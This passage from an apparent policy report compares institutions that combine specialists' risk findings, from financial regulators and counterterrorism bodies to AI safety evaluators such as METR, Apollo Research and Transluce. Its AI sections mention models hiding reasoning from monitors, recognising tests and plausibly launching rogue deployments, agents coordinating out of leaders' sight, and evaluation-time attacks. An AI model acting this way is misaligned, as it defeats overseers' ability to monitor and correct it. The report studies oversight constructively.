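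Leahey and colleagues' results partly support this view. In fields where interdisciplinary work was common, such as the life sciences, scientists who did it seemed to publish about as many papers as their colleagues or only slightly fewer. Alignment research is young, and most people in it trained in other fields, so it may resemble those fields. The burden of knowledge is also lighter when the literature on a topic goes back only a few years.

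However, some specialties are probably much easier to cross between than others. Interpretability researchers and evaluators work on the same models, write similar code and attend the same conferences. Governance researchers need to know about law and institutions, and security researchers about attackers and networks. In Leahey and colleagues' data, the penalty for crossing fields rose with the distance between them, so in alignment research it is probably smallest within the technical side.

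Informal publication also has limits. The newcomers to interpretability still missed years of relevant work, and security researchers often cannot publish informally. A popular forum post may start a conversation, but it is unclear how much the post helps its author get a job in another specialty.

### What could reward connecting?

The example of the ten researchers shows how private rewards can go wrong. The community as a whole gained by moving two people from specialist work to comparing findings if more than about 3% of dangers came in two pieces. Suppose now that each discovery earns a prize, that specialists share the prizes for dangers that one method can reveal, and that the two people who compare findings share the prizes for the rest. If q is the share of dangers that come in two pieces, the average chances of a prize are

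specialist: (1 − q) × 0.94 / 8

person comparing findings: q × 0.88 / 2

These are equal when q is about 21%. When q is between 3% and 21%, the community needs people to compare findings, but those people would win more prizes as specialists. If all ten shared the credit for joint discoveries, the people comparing findings would never win as many prizes as the specialists, who would collect prizes of both kinds. Ordinary ambition divided Kitcher's researchers efficiently between two methods, but it will not lead researchers to take on the work of comparing findings.

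A funder could change the incentive by funding work on a problem instead of a method. For example, a call for research on models that detect when they are being tested could require evaluators and interpretability researchers to apply together. The British experience is mildly encouraging. The share of investigators with money from at least two research councils rose from about 24% in 2006–2008 to 29% in 2016–2018, as the councils encouraged work across their boundaries. But Xiang and colleagues cite evidence that scientists avoid large changes of direction even when generous grants are available for a particular topic. The Australian results suggest that a call for joint applications would also need reviewers who can judge the combination as well as the parts.

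Paying people to combine existing findings, as synthesis centres do in ecology, would address the time spent learning and planning, which Leahey and colleagues identified as a drawback of interdisciplinary work, but it matters what the money funds. *Membership in team science institute enhances diversity of researchers’ collaboration networks* reports that researchers who joined a team science institute gained a wider mix of collaborators as a result. In Leahey and colleagues' sample, though, interdisciplinary work became no easier after a scientist joined a research centre. Those centres mainly connected universities with industry, so they are an imperfect test of paid synthesis.

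Employers and fellowship programmes could also give more credit for reviews that combine findings from several specialties. This would cost little, but the evidence for it is indirect. Wang and colleagues found that judging papers by early citations and journal prominence undervalues novel work, so hiring committees that rely on these measures will probably undervalue some useful connections between specialties. But the study excluded review articles, and a review can be useful without being novel. A committee might do better to ask whether anyone in another specialty changed their plans after reading the review.

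Joint supervision has somewhat better support. In Xiang and colleagues' data, a recommendation from someone who had published in the new field appeared to remove about three quarters of the penalty for changing fields. This effect was not statistically significant on their main measure of distance between fields, but it was on the other two. Applicants with such a referee may also have been better prepared. Fellowship programmes could test whether joint supervision itself helps by offering a second mentor from another specialty to a random half of the fellows who want one, then comparing where the two halves work two years later. The mentors might benefit too, since co-authors find a second project together easier.

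The most direct way to give someone a reason to connect subfields is to make one person responsible for a whole risk, such as planted behaviour, from the training data to the decision to release. That person would not need to earn citations and would have a reason to follow up connections, which most of the managers Burt studied did not do. There is little evidence from human teams on whether this works. Naming a safety lead was the most dependable remedy in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, but the team members were AI agents. Anthropic has teams that guard against accidental training on reasoning, but they had not yet met their target by August 2026.

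Such a post also needs a sensible measure of success. If a risk has a 10% chance of causing an incident in any year, someone who does nothing about it has a 90% chance of getting through a year without one. Anthropic's target, which limits how often graders see the reasoning, is more useful than a record of incidents because staff can check it without waiting for harm.

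## How have other fields tried to catch risks that fell between specialties?

A company can make one person responsible for a whole risk. That is harder when the risk spans several companies or government agencies, because nobody has authority over all of them. Governments met this problem in the 2008 financial crisis and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and after each they set up new bodies to combine what separate agencies knew. Ecologists built a research centre for a similar purpose without a disaster to prompt them. The new government bodies often had the relevant information, and sometimes understood it, but had trouble getting anyone to act on it.

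### The Queen's question

In November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed that the credit crunch was coming. Besley and Hennessy (2009) replied for the British Academy in *The Global Financial Crisis*, after a forum of economists, bankers, officials and journalists. They wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, though not its exact form, timing or ferocity. The Bank of England had published many warnings, and one major British bank reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers, but most risk calculations covered only a slice of financial activity.

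Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If they all hold the same assets, it could be close to 1%. Each bank's risk managers would report the same 1% in both cases, so somebody has to compare the banks to see the difference.

Besley and Hennessy wrote that "everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly", while no single authority had jurisdiction over the connected imbalances. The risk was therefore missed partly because nobody put the pieces together and partly because nobody was responsible for the whole. They also listed causes that better contact between specialists would not have removed. Households, banks and the government were all benefiting from the boom, and regulators faced pressure to regulate lightly.

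Other economists thought this answer inadequate. Hodgson's *Letter to the Queen* presents a rival reply from a group that also blamed economists' training for concentrating on mathematical technique and neglecting history and institutions. If they were right, a council of narrowly trained experts might share everything they knew and still miss the danger.

### The American council

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the other voting members are an independent insurance expert and the heads of eight federal financial regulators. Its main tasks include identifying threats to the financial system and responding to them, mostly by recommending that its members use their own powers.

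The Financial Stability Oversight Council can formally recommend that a regulator set stricter rules for an activity. The regulator must then adopt the recommended standards or explain in writing why not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), the council used this procedure once in 15 years, for money market funds in 2012. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission reportedly asked for the recommendation because most of the other commissioners would not vote for reform. The commission later changed its rules, so the recommendation may have helped break the deadlock.

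The council's strongest power is to place a large financial company that is not a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. It did this to four companies in 2013 and 2014. By 2018 none of the four was still under that supervision. A court ruling had released one, and the council had voted to release the other three. The Federal Reserve never finalised the stricter rules that were supposed to apply to them while they were supervised. One of the four, Prudential, had more assets when the council released it than when the council judged it a potential threat.

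That leaves the recommendations in the council's annual reports, which nobody has to answer. *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 164 recommendations from the 2015 to 2022 reports. About 55% named nobody to carry them out, and only 7% gave a date. Almost half of the actions they called for were to assess, monitor, coordinate or consider something. The council's staff replied that agencies help draft the recommendations and know which ones apply to them. That may be true, but an outsider reading the annual reports could not tell which agency had failed to act.

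### Twelve meetings about interest rates

The council's hardest test came in 2023, when three American banks failed while interest rates were rising. Higher rates reduce the value of older bonds. If new ten-year bonds pay 4% a year, an older bond that pays 1.5% and has ten years left is worth about 80% of its face value. A bank can survive such a loss by holding the bond until it matures, but not if its depositors want their money back first. Somebody has to look at the bank's bonds and its depositors together to judge the danger.

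The council identified the general problem before the first banks failed in March 2023. In its 2021 report, it asked regulators to make sure financial institutions were paying attention to higher inflation and interest rates. Its members and committees discussed interest-rate risk at 12 meetings between June 2022 and January 2023. In its 2022 report, it recommended that supervisors ensure banks had enough capital and liquidity and managed interest-rate risk soundly. In preliminary findings on two of the failed banks, GAO blamed risky business strategies and weak management of risk and liquidity.

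The council's lack of legal power explains only part of the failure, because the regulators that supervised the failed banks were members, took part in the discussions and could have acted themselves. No one seems to have decided which supervisor would check which banks by when, or what would happen if one did not. GAO suggested that the council review whether its procedures for following up recommendations were good enough, and repeated its 2016 advice that Congress align the council's powers with its mission.

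Officials moved much faster once the banks had failed. The law lets the government give extra help in resolving a failed bank if the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer recommend it and the Treasury Secretary agrees after consulting the President. They used this power within days, and GAO later concluded that this had probably helped prevent further instability. Several bodies had to combine their judgements, but each knew its part and one official made the final decision. Emergencies also focus people's attention, so the same arrangement might work less well for a risk that is still building.

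### The European board

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which began work in January 2011, brings together 78 institutions, including central banks and national supervisors. It cannot compel any of them to act, but those who receive its recommendations must either act or explain why they have not. The American council's formal procedure includes much the same rule, but the European board has used its version 30 times.

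The ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024) reports that recipients of the board's recommendations complied fully in 61% of cases and largely in 16%. In another 20% they did not act but gave a sufficient explanation, and there was only one case of non-compliance. These results call for some caution because senior figures from the board and its member institutions wrote the review. They also counted every recipient separately, so a recommendation to 90 authorities weighs 90 times as much as a recommendation to one.

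The board's warnings about housing are more informative, because it later checked whether countries had responded adequately. Between 2016 and 2021, it warned 18 countries about risks in their housing markets, and all 18 tightened their policies. The board judged that eight had done enough and ten had not, and it sent formal recommendations to eight of those ten. A public warning with no legal force can therefore prompt action, but most of these countries did too little in response to the warning alone.

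The board has had more trouble getting information. It receives some detailed data automatically, but to get figures on individual banks and insurers it has to justify each request, which is hard to do before anyone knows that a bank is in trouble. European agencies have always granted these requests, but the process is slow. During the market turmoil of March 2020 and March 2023, the board could not see how risks in institutions' assets were interacting with risks in their funding, the same comparison that mattered for the failed American banks. The review therefore asked for immediate and automatic access.

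### Intelligence before September 2001

The 9/11 Commission (2004) investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. American agencies already had several pieces of information about the plot. Early in 2000, the CIA learned that one future hijacker had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it put neither on a watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending people to American flight schools. The next month, agents in Minneapolis arrested a suspicious flight student without knowing about the Phoenix warning.

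Some of the information eventually reached the right agency. In late August 2001, the FBI began looking for the two men the CIA had known about, but it gave the search to a single agent and marked it as routine. The 9/11 Commission therefore considered phrases such as "connecting the dots" too narrow. In its examples, nobody was firmly in charge of the whole case and able to draw information from any agency, assign tasks and check that they were done.

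Intelligence officials also had an incentive not to share information. They could face penalties for disclosing too much, but the 9/11 Commission found that nobody was punished for sharing too little. The Commission proposed writing each report with the facts separate from the sources and methods behind them, so that more people could read the facts. AI security researchers could similarly tell other specialists that a type of safeguard has failed without describing how to break it.

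### The airliner plot of December 2009

Congress established the National Counterterrorism Center in 2004, largely as the 9/11 Commission had proposed. It became the government's main body for combining intelligence on terrorism, with staff from several agencies. It could plan operations across the government but not direct them.

On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. According to Senators Feinstein and Bond, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, the attack failed only because the bomb did not explode. Abdulmutallab's father had warned American officials about him the month before, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had information that partly identified him.

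The committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) listed 14 failures and concluded that the center was not adequately organised to do its job. Five years after Congress gave the center the task of combining intelligence on terrorism, no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking every terrorist threat. CBS News reported that analysts also lacked the technology to search all the data they had.

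The last five failures on the list, which Fox News reprinted, show that refusal to share information was only a small part of the problem. Only one involved the distribution of reports, and in that case analysts also failed to connect the reports they had. In the other four, the center's watchlisting office did no further research on Abdulmutallab, the National Security Agency neither pursued chances to learn more nor nominated him for a watchlist, and analysts concentrated on threats to American interests in Yemen rather than to the United States itself. Similarly, the AI agents in the clinic experiment often had all the facts but did not act on them.

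Hindsight makes the analysts' job look easier than it was. As with findings from the four specialties, there were far too many pairs of reports to check them all, and a father's worry about his son stands out much more after the son has boarded a plane with a bomb. If the center had investigated every warning as thoroughly as the committee wanted this one investigated, it would have needed many more analysts or would have neglected other threats. This is a reason to give analysts better search tools and clear priorities, but it does not excuse the failure to make anyone responsible for following up.

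### Ecologists in one room

The National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis opened in Santa Barbara, California, in 1995, with money from the US National Science Foundation. Ecologists had decades of field data, but most datasets covered a single species or place and stayed in the files of the people who had collected them. The center paid for working groups to meet for several days at a time and analyse existing data together. It had no authority over anyone, and it didn't need any because the groups usually produced scientific papers.

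Some of this work concerned dangers that no single specialty could measure. Specialists in fishing, pollution, shipping and climate each had maps of the harm they studied, but the separate maps could not show where the pressures overlapped. In 2008, a team led by Benjamin Halpern of the center combined 17 such global data sets and found that several human pressures at once were strongly affecting 41% of the ocean.

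*Collaboration and Productivity in Scientific Synthesis* (Hampton and Parker, 2011) examines what made the center's groups productive. It reports that face-to-face time was vital and increased the number of papers a group published. Meeting may not have caused the increase, since groups that were already doing well would have had more reason to meet again. Publications are also an imperfect measure, because a group could publish a great deal without finding any danger or changing anyone's plans.

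The result still suggests why these groups pooled their knowledge better than the students in the hidden-profile experiments. The ecologists had days to learn what their colleagues' numbers meant, and they had the data in front of them.

### What the bodies had and what they lacked

| Body | Detailed information | Duty to combine it | Power to act | Time together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial council | Partial | Set by law | Mostly advice | Frequent meetings |
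| European board | Partial, and slow for single firms | Set by law | Advice, with a duty to act or explain | Quarterly board meetings |
| Counterterrorism center in 2009 | Broad, but hard to search | Set by law, unclear in practice | Could plan but not direct operations | Daily work alongside other agencies |
| Ecology center | Full data for each project | Chosen by each group | Not needed | Several days at a time |

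Spending time together seems to help people understand a problem, but it does not make them act. For example, the American council discussed interest rates 12 times in eight months, and counterterrorism analysts from different agencies worked alongside each other. The ecologists benefited more from their meetings because they could complete the work themselves.

A legal duty is also not enough if no particular person has to carry it out. Congress gave the counterterrorism center the job of combining intelligence, but nobody at the center had clearly taken charge of following up a report like the one about Abdulmutallab. Most of the American council's recommendations, as written, had the same weakness. The European experience suggests that requiring a named authority to act or explain why it hasn't can help. Such a rule adds little burden and leaves a record that others can check.

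These comparisons rest on three well-known cases, two of which began with a disaster. The bodies differ in much more than the four features in the table, and their failures are easier to see than their successes. Nobody has counted the bank failures or attacks they averted, and a country that tightened its mortgage rules after a European warning cannot know whether it would otherwise have had a crash. The counterterrorism center may have stopped plots that remain secret.

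The lack of visible successes also makes such bodies hard to protect. The American council relies on data collected by the Office of Financial Research, whose staff is falling from 189 in the 2025 fiscal year to an estimated 72 in 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Office of Financial Research*. Congressional Republicans had tried to abolish the office in 2025, arguing that it duplicated work the council could do itself, as Government Executive (2026) reported. Under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the council itself has shifted from listing risks towards promoting growth, which he regards as the foundation of stability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability and Economic Growth* (2026). Because the Treasury Secretary, as chair, sets the council's agenda, one appointment can change which risks it looks for.

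It would take very little for the research office to be worth its cost. Its planned budget for 2027 is about $62 million. If a financial crisis costs $1 trillion, the office pays for itself by reducing the chance of a crisis in any year by

$62 million / $1 trillion ≈ 1 in 16,000

No record of past crises could reveal such a small effect. But the same calculation would justify almost any office that promised to prevent a disaster, so the office's supporters need evidence that arrives sooner. They have some, because the office recently began collecting data on part of the market for repurchase agreements, which are short-term loans backed by securities such as bonds. Regulators could already see $7 trillion of this lending, and the new data added more than $5 trillion. In the 2025 fiscal year, however, the office also closed the shared platform it had designed for all the council's agencies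 to analyse data together.

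## Which institutions connect alignment's subfields, and what have they caught?

Alignment research now has bodies that combine specialists' findings, most of them set up since 2023. Some people write summaries for governments, others check companies' arguments that their models are safe, and since October 2026 a few outsiders have worked inside the companies. Their best catches so far are weak steps in those arguments, which a specialist looking at one kind of evidence could easily have missed. But these bodies mostly cannot order a company to act, and they depend on companies for information.

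### A shared summary for governments

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park started the International AI Safety Report to give countries a common account of the science. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the team of more than 30 people who wrote the 2026 edition, which included staff of Apollo Research, GovAI and several universities. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and then nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed the whole text, as did AI companies and civil society groups. The writers kept full control of the content but made no policy recommendations.

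The half of the report about risks is mainly a list of eight sections, each five to eight pages long, on subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and the labour market. The evaluation incidents of 2026 would fit awkwardly there, because models carried out attacks that nobody had intended, and the report puts cyberattacks under malicious use but loss of control under malfunctions. No section is mainly about planted behaviour or failures among many agents.

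The other half covers remedies, such as testing, safeguards and monitoring. These concern all the specialties, since an unreliable test weakens the evidence about every risk. Bengio and colleagues also discuss models' ability to recognise tests, and they do so near the front, where an official who never reads evaluation papers would see it.

The writers summarise existing research, so they are better placed to connect known risks than to find new ones. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, but the 2026 edition leaves these to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. This makes room for more detail on the most advanced models, but it also puts safety and ethics in separate reports when researchers in those two fields already work separately.

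### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its authors break that conclusion into smaller claims and give evidence for each. In AI, one claim may rest on capability tests, another on interpretability and another on security controls, so specialists have to work out what their findings mean for a shared decision.

Anthropic wrote a pilot report of this kind in 2025 about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. It argued that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe in this way, for three reasons. The model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide what it was doing during them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Roughly speaking, a model would have to get past all three barriers to do serious harm. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance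 of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three claims are wrong is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 in 8,000

But researchers judge a model's goals partly from its written reasoning. If the model can hide its intentions, their evidence about its goals is much weaker. Suppose the claim about goals then has a 50% chance of being wrong. The chance that all three fail becomes

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1 in 800

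Once a newer model can do long tasks reliably, that barrier is gone and the figure rises to 1 in 40. A flaw in the claim about hiding therefore matters more as models improve, even if the argument stays the same.

The evaluators at METR objected in their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic had not specified which tasks were too complex for the model to hide its reasoning. They thought the model might manage simple thoughts about its goals, or about being tested, without writing them down. Anthropic might therefore have been overconfident about both the model's goals and Anthropic's own monitoring.

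METR also caught a faulty inference from a security finding to a claim about capability. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injection (text crafted to trick a model) as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR considered the two largely unrelated. A security specialist could have confirmed the vulnerability, and an evaluator could have confirmed that the model failed long tasks, without either noticing that the first finding did not support the second.

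METR still agreed that the risk was low, and it rated none of its objections as critical. Some of the benefit came before publication. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic improved its report in response. METR had also asked three questions that few specialists would have asked together: how Anthropic checked its monitors, whether training might have taught the model to disguise its reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle.

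In March 2026, METR reached a similar verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, but had doubts about the alignment assessment. Besides the problem of models recognising tests, METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR has been harsher about another part of Anthropic's case, the claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support that claim. By August, Anthropic still rated the risk "low" but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for the models, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

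The same commentary describes a broken link that Anthropic disclosed itself. The company had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests. After finding the gap, it changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one, because the earlier rating had apparently relied on a safeguard that was not fully working. An outside reviewer who checked only the argument's logic would not have found the gap.

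These reviews are a weak test of the method because they mostly concern models that both sides considered low-risk. The company would have much more reason to dispute a verdict that threatened a major launch, or to choose a friendlier reviewer next time.

### One team, four companies

A company can check its own safety case, but it cannot easily tell whether its rivals share a weakness it finds. METR looked for such shared weaknesses in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used them.

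The team examined what the models could do, how they were inclined to behave and how well the companies monitored them. It concluded that agents working inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Either finding alone would have been less worrying, because an agent is fairly safe if it has no reason to misbehave or cannot do much.

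Two months later, OpenAI's agents were coordinating on a message board while the people leading the company's response did not know what it meant. METR had described a similar failure, though in agents doing the company's work rather than taking a test. Both METR's description and the American financial council's discussions of interest rates before the 2023 bank failures correctly identified a general danger, but somebody still had to decide which system to check first.

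Companies can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's view that no single team could think of every useful test. But both teams were doing evaluations, so the exercise broadened that specialty and did little to connect it with alignment's other subfields.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Some severe risks arise while only the company's staff are using a model, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and testing a finished model could not have revealed that gap.

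In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

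OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming four assessors with separate tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems, documents and staff |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records of the run and saved versions of the model |
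| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | The tests, their transcripts and models' written reasoning |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Problems that appear during training | Models' internal activity |

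The terms at OpenAI are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce writes that this is not comparable to employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but he thought the assessors were well chosen and pointed out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

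### What assessors may publish

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that before these agreements, both companies had sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic ended up with no veto over METR's reports. It can remove information in predefined categories, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

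OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, although it may tell readers if OpenAI declined to confirm it. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of the principles covered in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers already give software companies time to do this.

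Transluce has a tighter restriction. It may study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it cannot publish results about such models. Apollo Research expects some of the most severe risks to appear first in these internal models. Transluce will still give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the research teams will see them.

An earlier METR project at Anthropic shows what deep access can add and how much of that the public may never see. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Because test scores could show that models were improving faster but not why, METR combined them with employee surveys, about 15 interviews, and data on computing power and staffing.

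METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The company's computing use had not grown fast enough to explain this, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. These findings required more than one kind of evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

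METR also saw two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2x, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the speed-up was so close to double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

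Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take much of this on trust. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the missing material, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The redactions in the 2025 sabotage report had been small, and METR had thought them reasonable. Companies may withhold more as assessors get closer to information that rivals want.

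### Do separate scopes recreate the division?

For GPT-5, OpenAI divided outside testing by subject, with separate assessments in areas such as deception, laboratory planning and hacking. The scopes of the new assessments overlap more. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will all look for signs that models work against their developers, but they will use different records, which is a sensible way to investigate the same question independently.

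A danger spread across different scopes would be harder to catch. Goodfire's interpretability researchers might see an odd signal during training, while Transluce notices that the model passes a test suspiciously easily. Transluce's published terms do not mention comparing findings with the other assessors, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers. So OpenAI's staff, and perhaps the board's safety committee, may be the only people who see both clues. None of the four focuses mainly on the security of test environments, which was the weak point in July. METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's monitors comes closest.

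It would be fairly cheap to reduce this problem. Four assessors form only six pairs. If each brought five findings that they could not explain, they would have

6 × 5 × 5 = 150 pairs of findings

to consider. At three minutes a pair, that is one working day. Confidentiality should be less of an obstacle than it is between companies, since all four assessors have agreements with OpenAI.

### Government institutes and the White House accord

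Britain's AISI employs evaluators, security staff and governance specialists, so it can combine their work without negotiating a contract. Its joint study of planted triggers, for example, required knowledge of how attackers poison data as well as the ability to train models.

AISI has the right mix of people, but it still depends on companies to hand over their models. In reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the American and British institutes on outside testing, and that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. But in September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, according to Ruberry (2026), *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

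The American government has recently pushed companies to build this capacity themselves. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before anyone has decided what they should check.

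The internal teams could fill an important gap if companies make each one responsible for whole risks and give it authority over security, training and release. A team that only collects reports from other departments will resemble the American financial council. The accord is also voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

The auditors' usefulness depends on whom companies hire. A firm used to financial audits can confirm that a control exists and that staff follow it, but may not know whether a model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic already works with several kinds of outside organisation, including the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Even if each did its part well, somebody would still have to combine the results.

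### Conferences

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to connect people rather than findings. Its first conference, held in Paris in February 2025, brought together researchers from the safety and ethics communities. At such a meeting, an evaluator can learn whom to call about a security problem, which may be more useful than any of the talks.

There seems to be no evidence yet that the association's conferences have led anyone to discover a risk. The ecologists' working groups met for several days and shared data, while people at a conference mostly hear about finished work. Security specialists also cannot discuss an unfixed weakness in front of hundreds of strangers. The association could help more by hosting small private groups that work on one risk, although companies would still have to let their staff bring the data.

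### Access, overlapping roles and shared blind spots

Nearly everyone who combines findings from different companies needs those companies' permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023. METR produced 12 of them with the developers, and the other three cover Chinese models with public weights. Assessors therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they judge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that even good access may achieve little if companies ignore the findings.

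Defenders can reply that METR has published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic and still received more access. Assessors can also disclose what they did not see, which helps readers decide how much to trust a verdict but does not help anyone find a danger in the missing material. The European financial board has asked for automatic access to detailed data for this reason, and an AI regulator would probably need the same right.

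METR also fills many roles. It reviews companies' risk reports, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and investigated the 2026 incidents. It belongs to a consortium run by the American standards agency, works with AISI, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

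METR does not accept payment for its assessments, and IT之家 reports that it takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. Its funders include government bodies such as AISI, which intends to have METR review AISI's own incident, so METR would be judging one of its funders. But people who have worked inside several companies are well placed to recognise a fault that the companies share. Having more organisations of this kind would keep that advantage and limit the harm if one of them had a conflict of interest or made a mistake.

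Adding assessors helps less if they all look for the same things. Suppose a common framework leaves out 10% of risks, and each assessor misses 20% of the risks that it includes. The share of risks that everyone misses is then

one assessor: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%

four assessors: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20⁴ ≈ 10.1%

A hundred assessors would still miss 10%. Apollo Research's proposed design, in which evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's safety claims, has this weakness too. If a company has never thought of a risk, it will make no claim about it for evaluators to check.

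The common standard AEF-1 avoids this drawback. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its assessments, which lets readers compare assessments without limiting what assessors may investigate. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to have a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* borrows a useful practice from security researchers for weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and treats flaws in a model's behaviour separately.

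To find risks that a framework leaves out, assessors need time to look where nobody has asked them to. METR's agreement with OpenAI allows some of this, since METR may set its own priorities and change its methods as it goes, but only within the one training run the agreement covers.
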